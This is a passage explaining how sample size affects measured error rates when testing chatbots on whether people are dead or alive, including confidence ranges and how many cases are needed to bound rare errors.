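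Chance can also decide the ranking when samples are small. With the higher penalty for false-dead errors, four more such errors by A would put B ahead again, and a difference of four in 200 can easily be chance. The sample of dead people needs to be large too. If a chatbot calls 3 of 30 dead people alive, its measured false-alive rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. With 30 errors among 300 dead people, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%.

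The rarer an error is, the more people a test must include to measure its rate. If a chatbot is tested on 300 living people and calls none of them dead, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 living people with no errors.
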